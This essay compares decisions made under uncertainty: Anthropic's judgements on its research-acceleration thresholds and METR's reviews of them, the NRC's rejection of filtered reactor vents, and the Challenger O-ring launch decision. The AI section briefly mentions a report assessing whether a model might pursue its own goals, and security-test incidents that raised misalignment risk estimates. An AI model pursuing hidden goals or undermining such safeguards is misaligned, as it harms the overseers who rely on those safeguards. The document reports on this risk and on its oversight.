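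Anthropic described its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it highly likely that models could cross the threshold in the near future. It also prepared a Sabotage Risk Report, which assessed the danger that the model might pursue its own goals and the safeguards against this. A model over the threshold would have needed ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case like this report. Anthropic therefore judged that the threshold didn't apply, but did most of what it would have required anyway. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that the model could be released under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's system for deciding this had broken down.

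### An outside check on the survey

The survey respondents worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model and chose which answers to question. Anthropic had an internal check, but everyone involved in it was also part of the company. One team wrote the assessment of the model's capabilities, a separate team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision.

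In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which it sent to Anthropic in April 2026, METR concluded that the survey answers provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest option for the main question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it near zero. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The main question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which might have encouraged sceptical answers. METR had also found in its own experiments that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

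The follow-up was also one-sided. Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, though some of the other eleven might also have misunderstood the threshold. This could lower the number of positive answers but not raise it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" the first time. METR considered "0 of 16" inaccurate because, after follow-up, fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one had not given a direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear in a revised Risk Report.

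Although METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it removed nothing from it.

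METR also objected that full automation was the wrong thing to look for. Progress might accelerate enormously if AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment, even if people still chose the direction of research.

### From replacing researchers to doubling the pace

Under version 3 of the policy, an AI system can reach the research threshold by doubling the pace of progress, even if it cannot replace Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that "progress" means the overall improvement in AI capabilities, not the productivity of individual researchers. A survey of how much faster people feel they are working therefore does not measure that pace.

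On 1 September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It judged that the model's effect on the speed of research was in line with existing trends, but raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in security tests had made it less certain. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its measurements did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI. In both cards, it said outside testing was consistent with its assessment of the model's research ability.

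Anthropic estimates the pace by combining many benchmark scores into an index and comparing how fast the index has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. METR studied the question inside the company for 11 weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR had access to results for unreleased models. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

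| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× | Not given here |
| METR, using Anthropic's index | 1.9× | 1.5–2.8× |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4× | Not given here |
| METR, across methods of analysis | No single figure | 1.1–2.9× |
| Anthropic, with Claude Mythos 5.2 | 1.88× | 1.62–2.28× |

METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It warned that the index, which measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, might exaggerate the real improvement. These numerical estimates depend on someone's judgement about which models to include and how to analyse them, and different reasonable choices put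 the result on either side of 2.

Staff gave a much more dramatic estimate. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into them. Staff opinion had helped to clear a model in February, but by October the polls would have suggested, if anyone had relied on them, that the threshold had been passed by a wide margin. METR distrusted such surveys whether they suggested that a model was below the threshold or above it.

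METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration could help other developers go faster.

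Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card estimates the pace of progress at 1.88 times the earlier pace, and 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. Anthropic still said it believed that using the model internally did not double the company's progress. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling from those figures. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

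The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. The policy applies when Anthropic observes "or expects" the specified acceleration. The company again relied on judgement, this time to its disadvantage, basing its determination on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

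Anthropic had treated similar evidence differently in 2025. Opus 4's uplift was below the acceptable limit, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. The best estimate for Mythos 5.2 was also just below its limit, with a range that extended past it, but Anthropic initially decided that the model had not reached the threshold. The two thresholds concern different dangers and come from different versions of the policy, so the comparison does not prove bias, but it does show that a company can treat a result just below a limit either as a reason for caution or as a passing result.

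### Whether judgement may clear a model

One way to limit this freedom is to let judgement only add caution. A worried expert could stop a release that the tests allowed, but staff confidence could not replace a test that the model had failed or that had become too easy to measure its abilities. This rule would have allowed the ASL-3 decision for Opus 4, but it would not have let Anthropic clear Opus 4.6 based on a survey.

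The case for the rule is that the people who decide have a strong reason to find a model safe. Karnofsky felt that pressure when the alternative was a pause. If judgement can only add caution, a company gains nothing by encouraging staff to give reassuring answers, though it might still discourage them from raising concerns.

The main difficulty with the rule is that a model can exceed the marks on a test without being dangerous. Almost every capable model would eventually do so on Anthropic's old programming problems, and the rule would treat each one as over the threshold until someone made a harder test. METR's review suggests that this would have been a false alarm for Opus 4.6. The rule also gives a developer a reason to choose tests that its models are likely to fail, since only a low score would allow release. That would move the bias from the judgement to the design of the tests,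 where outsiders might find it harder to see.

How much certainty is needed to clear a model depends on what the developer would otherwise have to do. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, L the expected harm if it has and the developer adds no safeguard, and C the cost of a safeguard that would prevent the harm. The safeguard is worth adding if

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

If the harm would be 100 times the burden of the safeguard, the developer should add the safeguard whenever p is above 1%. An answer of "less than 50%" is then almost useless, so METR's suggestion of a "very unlikely" option, below 1%, matters. If the safeguard were a long pause with a burden half as large as the harm, p would have to exceed 50%, and the survey's question would have been about precise enough. On this reasoning, Anthropic was right to write the Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 even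 though its staff doubted that the model had crossed the threshold, because writing a report is a small burden compared with the harm it might help prevent.

A developer may still do this calculation badly, since it pays most of C while other people would suffer most of L. It might also exaggerate the cost of a safeguard it does not want. But the calculation suggests a compromise between forbidding reassuring judgements and accepting them freely. A developer should never skip a cheap precaution on judgement alone, and it should need much better support for its judgement before skipping an expensive precaution against a severe harm.

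A decision to release would be better supported if Anthropic stated, before anyone saw the results, what would count against it. Anthropic had no such rule for its survey, and Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the biology tests for Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but he does not know what higher number would have changed the decision.

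## Filtered reactor vents after Fukushima: a measure that failed the cost-benefit test

Anthropic and xAI kept revising their release rules while using them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the country's civilian reactors, had decades of practice in comparing the costs and benefits of proposed safety requirements, and its guidance covered benefits that could not be quantified. In November 2012, its staff recommended requiring filtered reactor vents, although the quantified benefits were about a twelfth of the cost. The staff argued that the unquantified benefits made up the difference, but the agency's commissioners did not order the vents.

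### A filter for 31 reactors

The measure was a filter on the vents of 31 boiling-water reactors at 20 sites. Each reactor has a containment, a sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the fuel melts. These containments follow two designs, Mark I and Mark II. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *More Pressure Venting Improvements to Be Required for Some Nuclear Plants* (2013), a Mark I's main containment is one-eighth the size of the containment at a pressurized-water reactor, the other common type, and a Mark II's is one-sixth. An NRC task force concluded that its small size made the Mark I relatively likely to fail.

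Operators can open a vent to lower the pressure before the containment bursts. If the fuel has already melted, radioactive material escapes through the vent along with steam and hydrogen. A pool of water inside the containment can trap some of this material, but how much depends on the accident. A filter on the vent would trap most of the rest.

The tsunami of March 2011 led to core damage at three of the six reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan. Operators struggled to vent the containments, which failed, and hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings. A year later the NRC ordered the owners of 31 American reactors to install reliable vents for use before core damage. The order did not settle whether the vents should also work after the fuel had melted, or whether they needed filters. The staff addressed both questions in a paper, SECY-12-0157. One of its enclosures, NRC's *Evaluation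 of Options*, compares four courses of action.

| Option | Estimated cost of plant changes, per reactor |
|---|---|
| Keep the 2012 order and add nothing | None |
| Require a stronger vent that works after the fuel has melted | $2 million |
| Require a stronger vent with a filter | $15 million |
| Set a standard for limiting releases and let each owner choose how to meet it | Probably between $2 million and $15 million |

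According to *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (Kearney, 2012), the nuclear industry and the NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred the last option. NRC staff thought it would work but take too long. The industry's own trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, expected at least two years of meetings before owners could start the engineering.

### What the staff could count

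The NRC measures the radiation dose to a population in person-rem, the sum of each person's dose in rem. A thousand people who each receive one rem have a collective dose of 1,000 person-rem, and so do ten thousand people who each receive a tenth of a rem. In 2012 the agency valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000.

Staff assumed that an accident in which the vent mattered would happen 2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year at each reactor, or once in 50,000 years of operation. Using this frequency and computer simulations of the releases, they estimated that people within 50 miles would receive an expected 10.2 person-rem a year from each reactor without further changes, and 2.0 with a filtered vent. The vent would therefore avert 8.2 person-rem a year. These figures are small because the dose from an accident is multiplied by its low annual frequency. If such an accident happened, the filtered vent would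 avert about 8.2 / 0.00002 = 410,000 person-rem.

The reactors had an average of 25 years left on their licences, and staff discounted future benefits by 3% a year. The benefit to public health was therefore

8.2 × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03 ≈ $290,000

for each reactor. The last factor, about 17.6, converts a yearly benefit over 25 years into a single present value. Staff treated workers' doses and damage to property in the same way.

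| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Filtered vent |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' health | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Property outside the plant | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Property at the plant | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefit | $0.78 million | $1.34 million |
| Total cost | $2.03 million | $16.13 million |
| Shortfall | $1.25 million | $14.8 million |

Both devices failed the cost-benefit test. The filtered vent compared even less favorably with the cheaper device, a stronger vent without a filter, than with doing nothing. Adding the filter brought another $0.56 million in benefits for another $14.1 million in costs, a ratio of 1 to 25. Some outsiders also thought the $15 million estimate was too low and that a filtered vent might cost $30 million to $45 million.

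### Why a rare accident defeats the filter

A filter does nothing to make an accident less likely. If f is the yearly frequency of accidents and L is the harm that the device averts in each one, its value is

17.6 × f × L.

The staff's figures imply that L was about $3.8 billion. But each reactor had only about one chance in 2,000 of needing the filter in 25 years, and its owner would have to pay for it either way. For the benefit to cover the cost, the accident would have to be 12 times as frequent as staff assumed, or the filter would have to avert about $46 billion of harm each time.

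The calculated value of a filter also falls when owners get better at preventing accidents. If new emergency pumps halved the frequency of core damage, the filter's benefit would halve too, to $0.67 million. This makes sense if the frequency estimate is right, since there is less reason to pay for a filter that nobody is likely to need. But if the estimate is too low, the calculation undervalues the filter, because people near the plant are more likely to need it than the estimate implies.

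An earlier stage of the NRC's procedure had a similar gap. Before comparing costs with benefits, staff must show that a requirement would substantially increase safety, and they usually measure this by the change in the frequency of core damage. A device that only limits the consequences of core damage does not change that frequency. The guidance acknowledged the problem and left such cases to management on the grounds that they were rare. Senior managers judged that the vents deserved a full analysis, which kept the filter under consideration when the usual test would have excluded it.

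Staff then tested other assumptions, and the filtered vent passed only when more than one changed in its favour. With accidents ten times as frequent, it still fell short by $2.7 million. It passed, by $353,000, only when staff also doubled the value of a person-rem to $4,000, a change the agency was considering. In another simulation, where the pool and the water sprays trapped little radioactive material, the filter averted nearly 4 million person-rem, worth $2.8 million, and the economic damage came to $33 billion, worth another $11.6 million. With the original figures for workers and plant property, the total was about $14.9 million, still less than the cost.

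### Eleven factors without numbers

NRC staff wrote that the agency "is not constrained by quantitative cost/benefit calculations." It could require a device regardless of cost if it was needed for adequate protection of the public. Otherwise, it could decide that unquantified benefits justified the cost. Staff took the second approach and listed eleven factors.

The most important was defence in depth, the principle that safety should not depend on any single layer of protection. At a nuclear plant the layers are preventing core damage, containing radioactive material if prevention fails, and evacuating or sheltering people if containment fails. In an earlier study of one plant with a Mark I containment, the NRC had estimated the chance of containment failure after core damage at about 75%. Regulators had accepted such weak containment partly because the protection against core damage seemed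 so strong.

Defence in depth is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on estimating the frequency of core damage correctly. If core damage happens once in 50,000 years, a containment that fails 75% of the time allows a release about once in 67,000 years, and one that fails 10% of the time allows a release once in 500,000 years. If core damage is actually ten times more frequent than regulators estimated, those intervals shrink to about 6,700 and 50,000 years. The plant with the better containment is then still almost as safe as regulators believed the weaker plant to be.

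Staff added that the layers at these reactors were not independent. A long loss of power can stop core cooling and also endanger the containment, as it did at Fukushima. They also mentioned accidents at several reactors on one site, which their calculation had left out, and large earthquakes and floods, whose frequency is hard to estimate from short historical records. Tribe had raised a similar objection to the use of partial calculations in court.

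Staff also expected operators to be more confident about opening a vent, "or at least less stressed", if a filter would catch most of the radioactive material. An account of Fukushima in Power Magazine gives some support for this. It quotes Doug True, the president of an engineering firm, who blamed the late venting that led to the hydrogen explosions on delays in the decision to vent and trouble opening the valves. A filter might have made the decision easier, but it would not have helped open the valves.

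Staff also cited hydrogen control, easier evacuation, and the practice of other countries, most of which had fitted or planned filters on reactors with these containments. Two of the eleven factors counted against new requirements. A 1985 NRC policy held that existing plants needed no further action on severe accidents without significant new information, and imposing requirements on only two containment designs might lead to inconsistent treatment of other reactors.

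To relate the eleven factors to the calculation, staff charted the combinations of accident frequency and damage at which a filter's benefits would cover its cost. Their best estimate lay outside that region. They could not quantify the factors, but argued that each one affected either the frequency or the damage and so moved the estimate towards the region or away from it. They concluded that the filter was justified once all the factors were taken into account.

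The chart organizes the argument clearly, but it does not show how much any factor changes the estimate. To close the gap, the unquantified benefits had to be worth about 11 times everything staff had counted. Several of the factors also supported the stronger vent almost as well as they supported the filter. For example, an unfiltered vent also releases hydrogen and relieves pressure in an accident caused by an earthquake. The best arguments for the filter itself concerned contamination, evacuation and operators' willingness to vent.

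### The decision of March 2013

At a meeting in January 2013, NRC chairman Allison Macfarlane said Fukushima had highlighted the difficulties these containments can face from excess pressure and hydrogen. In March the Commission announced a two-track approach. It ordered the stronger vents and told staff to develop a rule, possibly involving filters, on cooling melted fuel and retaining radioactive material. It also told staff to ask for guidance on "the use of qualitative factors", the agency's term for reasons without numbers.

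Macfarlane was the only commissioner to vote for the filter, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, which called the outcome "a flat out denial of public safety" to save the industry money. Power Magazine reported that many people saw the outcome as a victory for the industry, although industry representatives denied having opposed filters.

The stronger vent had failed the numerical test too, and the Commission ordered it anyway. NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors*, which staff compiled the following year, includes that order among the decisions that the numbers alone may not have justified. It cites defence in depth, hydrogen control, external events and the management of severe accidents, all of which staff had also used to support the filter. So the commissioners were willing to consider unquantified factors. One difference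 was that these factors had to be worth about 1.6 times the counted benefits to justify the stronger vent, compared with 11 times for the filter.

### What the NRC had approved before

In August 2014, Mark Satorius, the head of the NRC's staff, defended the existing practice in the staff's reply, *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses* (SECY-14-0087). NRC guidance had told staff since 1977 to consider both quantitative and qualitative evidence. A 1993 presidential order, which did not bind the NRC, gave other federal agencies similar instructions, describing some costs and benefits as "difficult to quantify but nevertheless essential to consider". The NRC's guidance also said that staff should not omit a factor merely because they could not quantify it, but that even an inexact number was better than none.

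Satorius distinguished cases by which costs and benefits staff could quantify. For many security rules, staff could estimate the cost but none of the benefits. For other proposals, the quantified benefits already exceeded the cost, and the unquantified factors strengthened the case. The filter was a harder case because staff had quantified some of the benefits, found them too small to justify the cost, and relied on the unquantified ones. Staff also sometimes mentioned minor factors without relying on them and left the commissioners to weigh them.

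The list of past decisions has 15 entries for which the numbers may not have been enough. For four of them, staff had estimated the cost but not the benefits.

| Requirement | Year | Net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security at power reactors | 2009 | $590–857 million |
| Checks that workers are fit for duty | 2008 | $445–694 million |
| Emergency preparedness | 2011 | $60–76 million |
| Assessment of aircraft impacts | 2009 | $5–6 million |

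By the staff's estimate, filtered vents for all 31 reactors would have cost about $500 million and brought about $42 million in quantifiable benefits. The Commission approved a security rule that cost more and had no estimate of its benefits. A low estimate may hurt a measure's chances more than no estimate. The comparison is only suggestive, because an attack on a plant is a different danger from an accident, and a good estimate might have justified the security rule. But if commissioners are harder on measures with low estimates than on those with none, staff who believe in a measure have a reason not to estimate its benefits. The guidance on inexact numbers counters this incentive if staff follow it.

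The Commission did not always accept unquantified reasons. In 2006 it refused to issue a letter to reactor owners about electrical faults caused by fires. Staff had used such reasons to support the letter, although its calculated costs exceeded its benefits by more than $50 million.

Satorius conceded that the guidance did not specify which methods staff should use or how much weight to give each factor. He asked whether different employees with the same information would reach the same recommendation, and acknowledged a perception that staff could use such factors arbitrarily. Nuclear plant owners make investments that last for decades, and he saw that unpredictable requirements could appear to threaten regulatory stability. The filter analysis gives some support to this worry. Staff never said at what price they would have stopped recommending the filter, and defence in depth has no natural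 limit, since it could also justify a second filter behind the first.

He proposed keeping the framework and adding a set of methods to the guidance. These included working out how large an unquantified benefit would have to be for a measure's total benefits to cover its cost, and calculating the result under extreme assumptions. He expected this to make decisions more consistent and transparent but to require more work. He also warned that a formal process might make the judgements look more objective than they were.

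### "A surrogate for laziness"

Five days after the date on that paper, staff presented it to a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices Subcommittee* (2014), records that one member, John Stetkar, asked whether staff were using qualitative factors as "a surrogate for laziness". He said that when data are scarce, analysts can still calculate how uncertain they are and show the result to the people who decide. As an example, he said he might have invested differently if somebody had told him in 2006 that he had a 3% chance of losing 40% of his net worth.

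Fred Schofer, one of the staff, called the phrase "unusually harsh". He said that some quantities are too uncertain to express usefully as numbers and that staff do not always have the resources for more research. But he agreed that staff should quantify uncertainty where they had the data, and said they planned to do so more often.

William Shack, a consultant to the committee, used the filter as his example. Staff had shown that it would fail the cost-benefit test at the lower accident frequency and pass at a much higher one, but had not said how likely the higher one was. They had also said that the damage might be ten times greater, again without giving a probability. Shack also complained that they seemed reluctant to vary more than one quantity at a time.

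An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that accidents are ten times as frequent as staff assumed and, independently, a 10% chance that the filter would avert ten times as much harm. Each possibility multiplies the expected benefit by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so the benefit rises from $1.34 million to about $4.8 million, well short of the cost. But the two errors might have the same cause, such as an underestimate of earthquakes that damage several reactors at once. If both are ten times larger in the same 10% of cases, the expected benefit is

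0.9 × $1.34 million + 0.1 × $134 million ≈ $14.6 million,

which is close to the cost of $16.1 million. The decision may therefore depend on whether the errors are likely to occur together. Staff had described both possibilities in words, under headings such as multi-unit accidents and external events, but without a calculation a commissioner could not tell whether they were worth $3 million or $13 million.

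Stetkar's criticism applies to only some of the eleven factors. Analysts can put a range on the frequency of earthquakes, but they would find it much harder to estimate how much sooner a plant manager would open a vent that had a filter, or the value of a second layer of protection against unforeseen dangers.

### The Commission's answer and a second calculation

The Commission replied to Satorius on 4 March 2015. According to NRC's *Responses to Questions* (2015), the Commission would let staff identify and evaluate qualitative factors, but the commissioners would decide whether to consider them and how much they should count. The decision kept these factors in the papers that reached the commissioners but gave staff less power to settle a case with them.

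Some members of Congress were still concerned. In July 2015 Senator James Inhofe and others wrote to the chairman about the agency's "Growing Use of Qualitative Factors", a phrase from the title of the correspondence, NRC's *Letter from Senator James Inhofe, et al., to Chairman Burns* (2015). Two House members asked how staff could consider these factors if the Commission had reserved that for itself. The NRC answered that the commissioners needed the staff's evaluation to make a reasoned decision.

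Staff withdrew their support for filters in June 2015, after redoing their analysis. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, explained that the first analysis had relied on a general estimate of the frequency of core damage. The new one followed accidents step by step from a long loss of power, including losses caused by earthquakes, and included portable pumps and other equipment that owners had added since Fukushima. Its estimate was lower. Staff also found that pumping water into the containment from outside would protect it in many accidents even without a filter, and that in some accidents the radioactive material would bypass the filter.

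In 2012 staff treated uncertainty as a reason to act, but better information later weakened their case. This supports those who wanted more analysis before spending $500 million. The original recommendation may still have been reasonable, since nobody knew in advance which way the estimate would move, and some of the improvement came from equipment that was not yet in place.

The new analysis also used a stricter test. Senior managers had decided in 2012 that the vents might be a substantial improvement in safety, but staff now compared the filter with the NRC's numerical goals for the risk of death to people near a plant. Even without a filter, the risk of a fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the goal, so any further reduction was too small to count as substantial, whatever the cost. Staff noted that filters did better on measures outside the test, such as how much land would be uninhabitable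 and how many people would have to stay away from home.

Critics thought Fukushima had revealed exactly those losses. Evacuation there had protected people from high radiation doses, as the NRC staff wrote in 2012, but evacuation doesn't protect land or a local economy. Pilgrim Watch, a citizens' group, had called the NRC's cost-benefit tools outdated. When the agency declined in December 2014 to reconsider its decision, Beyond Nuclear (2014) accused it of ignoring independent experts, including the National Research Council, to protect a struggling industry.

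Most other countries decided differently. According to Satorius, regulators there seemed to think it was enough that filters reduce the harm from a severe accident, whereas the NRC multiplied that benefit by the low probability that the filters would be needed. Regulators who accept the same facts about filters can therefore disagree about whether to require them, depending on how much they trust the estimate of that probability.

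Staff still wanted a rule requiring owners to be able to pump in water from outside. This also failed the numerical test, but it cost very little because owners already planned to do it to comply with the 2013 order, which was not true of the filter. In August 2015 the Commission ended the rulemaking and left the 2013 order in place without adding either requirement.

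## Challenger, Columbia and NASA's independent technical authority

Unlike the NRC's commissioners, who had read their staff's unquantified reasons for a filter before deciding against it, the senior NASA managers who approved the space shuttle Challenger's last launch never heard the engineers' main objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended waiting for warmer weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the decision from charts and testimony.

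### The seals and the earlier damage

Each booster was a stack of steel segments joined at field joints, where two rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping. The pressure at ignition bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to fill, so the first ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second. If it moved too late, gas could blow past and erode it, and the second ring might by then have lost contact with the metal. Since December 1982, NASA had classed the seal as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

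The clearest warning about cold came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F, the lowest temperature up to then. When Thiokol's engineers took the boosters apart, they found that soot had passed the first ring in two field joints and turned the grease behind it jet black. The following month Thiokol told NASA that cold made such leaks more likely, but called the condition acceptable.

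Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

That summer Thiokol found that in another type of joint, at the nozzle, the first ring had never sealed on an April flight and the second had begun to erode. According to the Rogers Commission, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, responded with a "launch constraint", which required a review of the problem before each flight. He then waived it every time, and the most senior shuttle managers didn't know it existed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company in July that a similar failure in a field joint could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its members began a report with "HELP!" and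 complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work.

### The teleconference

Forecasters expected temperatures below freezing on the morning of 28 January. At about 8:45 the evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began a conference call with NASA managers at Kennedy Space Center in Florida and Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters.

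Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would be harder and would seal more slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. NASA asked him to quantify his concerns, and he said he could not. He later testified that he had no data to do so, but knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Somebody pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage at 53°F had been much worse. When NASA asked again for data, he said he had been trying to get more measurements of the rubber's resilience since October.

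He did have some numbers. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, he recalls that his charts included the early resilience results. But he had no figure connecting temperature to the chance that a joint would fail.

Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

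Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching, while admitting that the temperature data were inconclusive. Half an hour later Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about bad weather in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the argument about the seals, which he considered resolved at his level.

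The managers who favoured launching also had numbers. O-rings with cuts 0.125 inches deep had still sealed in tests, and the deepest erosion found in a field joint was 0.053 inches. O-rings had also sealed against cold gas at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. Thiokol had supposedly qualified the motor for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy applied that range to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, told him this was asinine, because so much propellant would stay warm for hours even if the air were at 100 below zero. As Mulloy read the limit, the launch met it, but the limit did not cover the O-rings the engineers were worried about.

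The burden of proof had also shifted. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified. As with Anthropic's tests of uplift, the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof. In an ordinary readiness review, the same uncertainty would have counted against the launch.

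### What counted as evidence at NASA

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She found that NASA and Thiokol shared a standard for technical arguments. Engineers had to support their claims with measurements and tests, and colleagues considered intuition and visual impressions too subjective to settle a question of flight safety. Boisjoly's photographs of black grease therefore carried little weight. His side had also prepared its charts in a few hours and included results that seemed to contradict its conclusion, so its case for delay was weak by the shared standard.

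Vaughan also described a longer process, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had not expected the rings to erode at all. When damaged rings still sealed, they analysed the damage, decided it was tolerable and treated similar damage on later flights as normal. Calculations made this easier because they could make a defect look controlled when nobody fully understood its cause. At one stage NASA's reviewers put the worst predicted erosion at 0.090 inches and the most a ring could survive at 0.095, a margin of about 5%, and accepted the risk.

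### The analysis nobody made

Another explanation is that NASA and Thiokol used too few numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis and quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) supplied the calculation that Boisjoly could not give.

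They used 23 of the 24 earlier flights, each with six field joints. During the teleconference, participants had compared temperatures for only the seven flights with damage, because they assumed there was nothing to learn about the effect of cold from undamaged flights. Simonoff (1999) lists the temperature and the number of damaged O-rings for all 23 flights, which fall into three groups.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged O-rings | Share of first rings damaged |
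|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 | 21% |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3% |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4% |

The relationship between temperature and ring damage becomes visible only when the undamaged flights are included, all sixteen of which took place at 66°F or above. Among the damaged flights alone, temperature seems not to matter, because two rings were damaged at 53°F, two at 75°F and one on each flight in between. If temperature had no effect and seven of the 23 flights suffered damage at random, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven is 35/8,855, or about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the calculation uses a dividing line chosen after seeing the data.

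In *Challenger*, a teaching note based on the introduction to Dalal and colleagues' article, Cherry suggests that one flight may have hidden the pattern. If the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two, the people on the call might have seen a downward trend even in the incomplete plot.

Dalal and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with some other quantity. The estimated probability follows an S-shaped curve and always stays between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses the curve that makes the observed record of damage most probable. For the 23 flights in the table, the probability that a given joint suffers damage at temperature t is

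p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(5.085 − 0.1156t)))

At 60°F this gives 0.14, or just under one damaged joint per flight. At 31°F, the temperature Dalal and colleagues used for the launch, it gives 0.82, or about five of the six joints.

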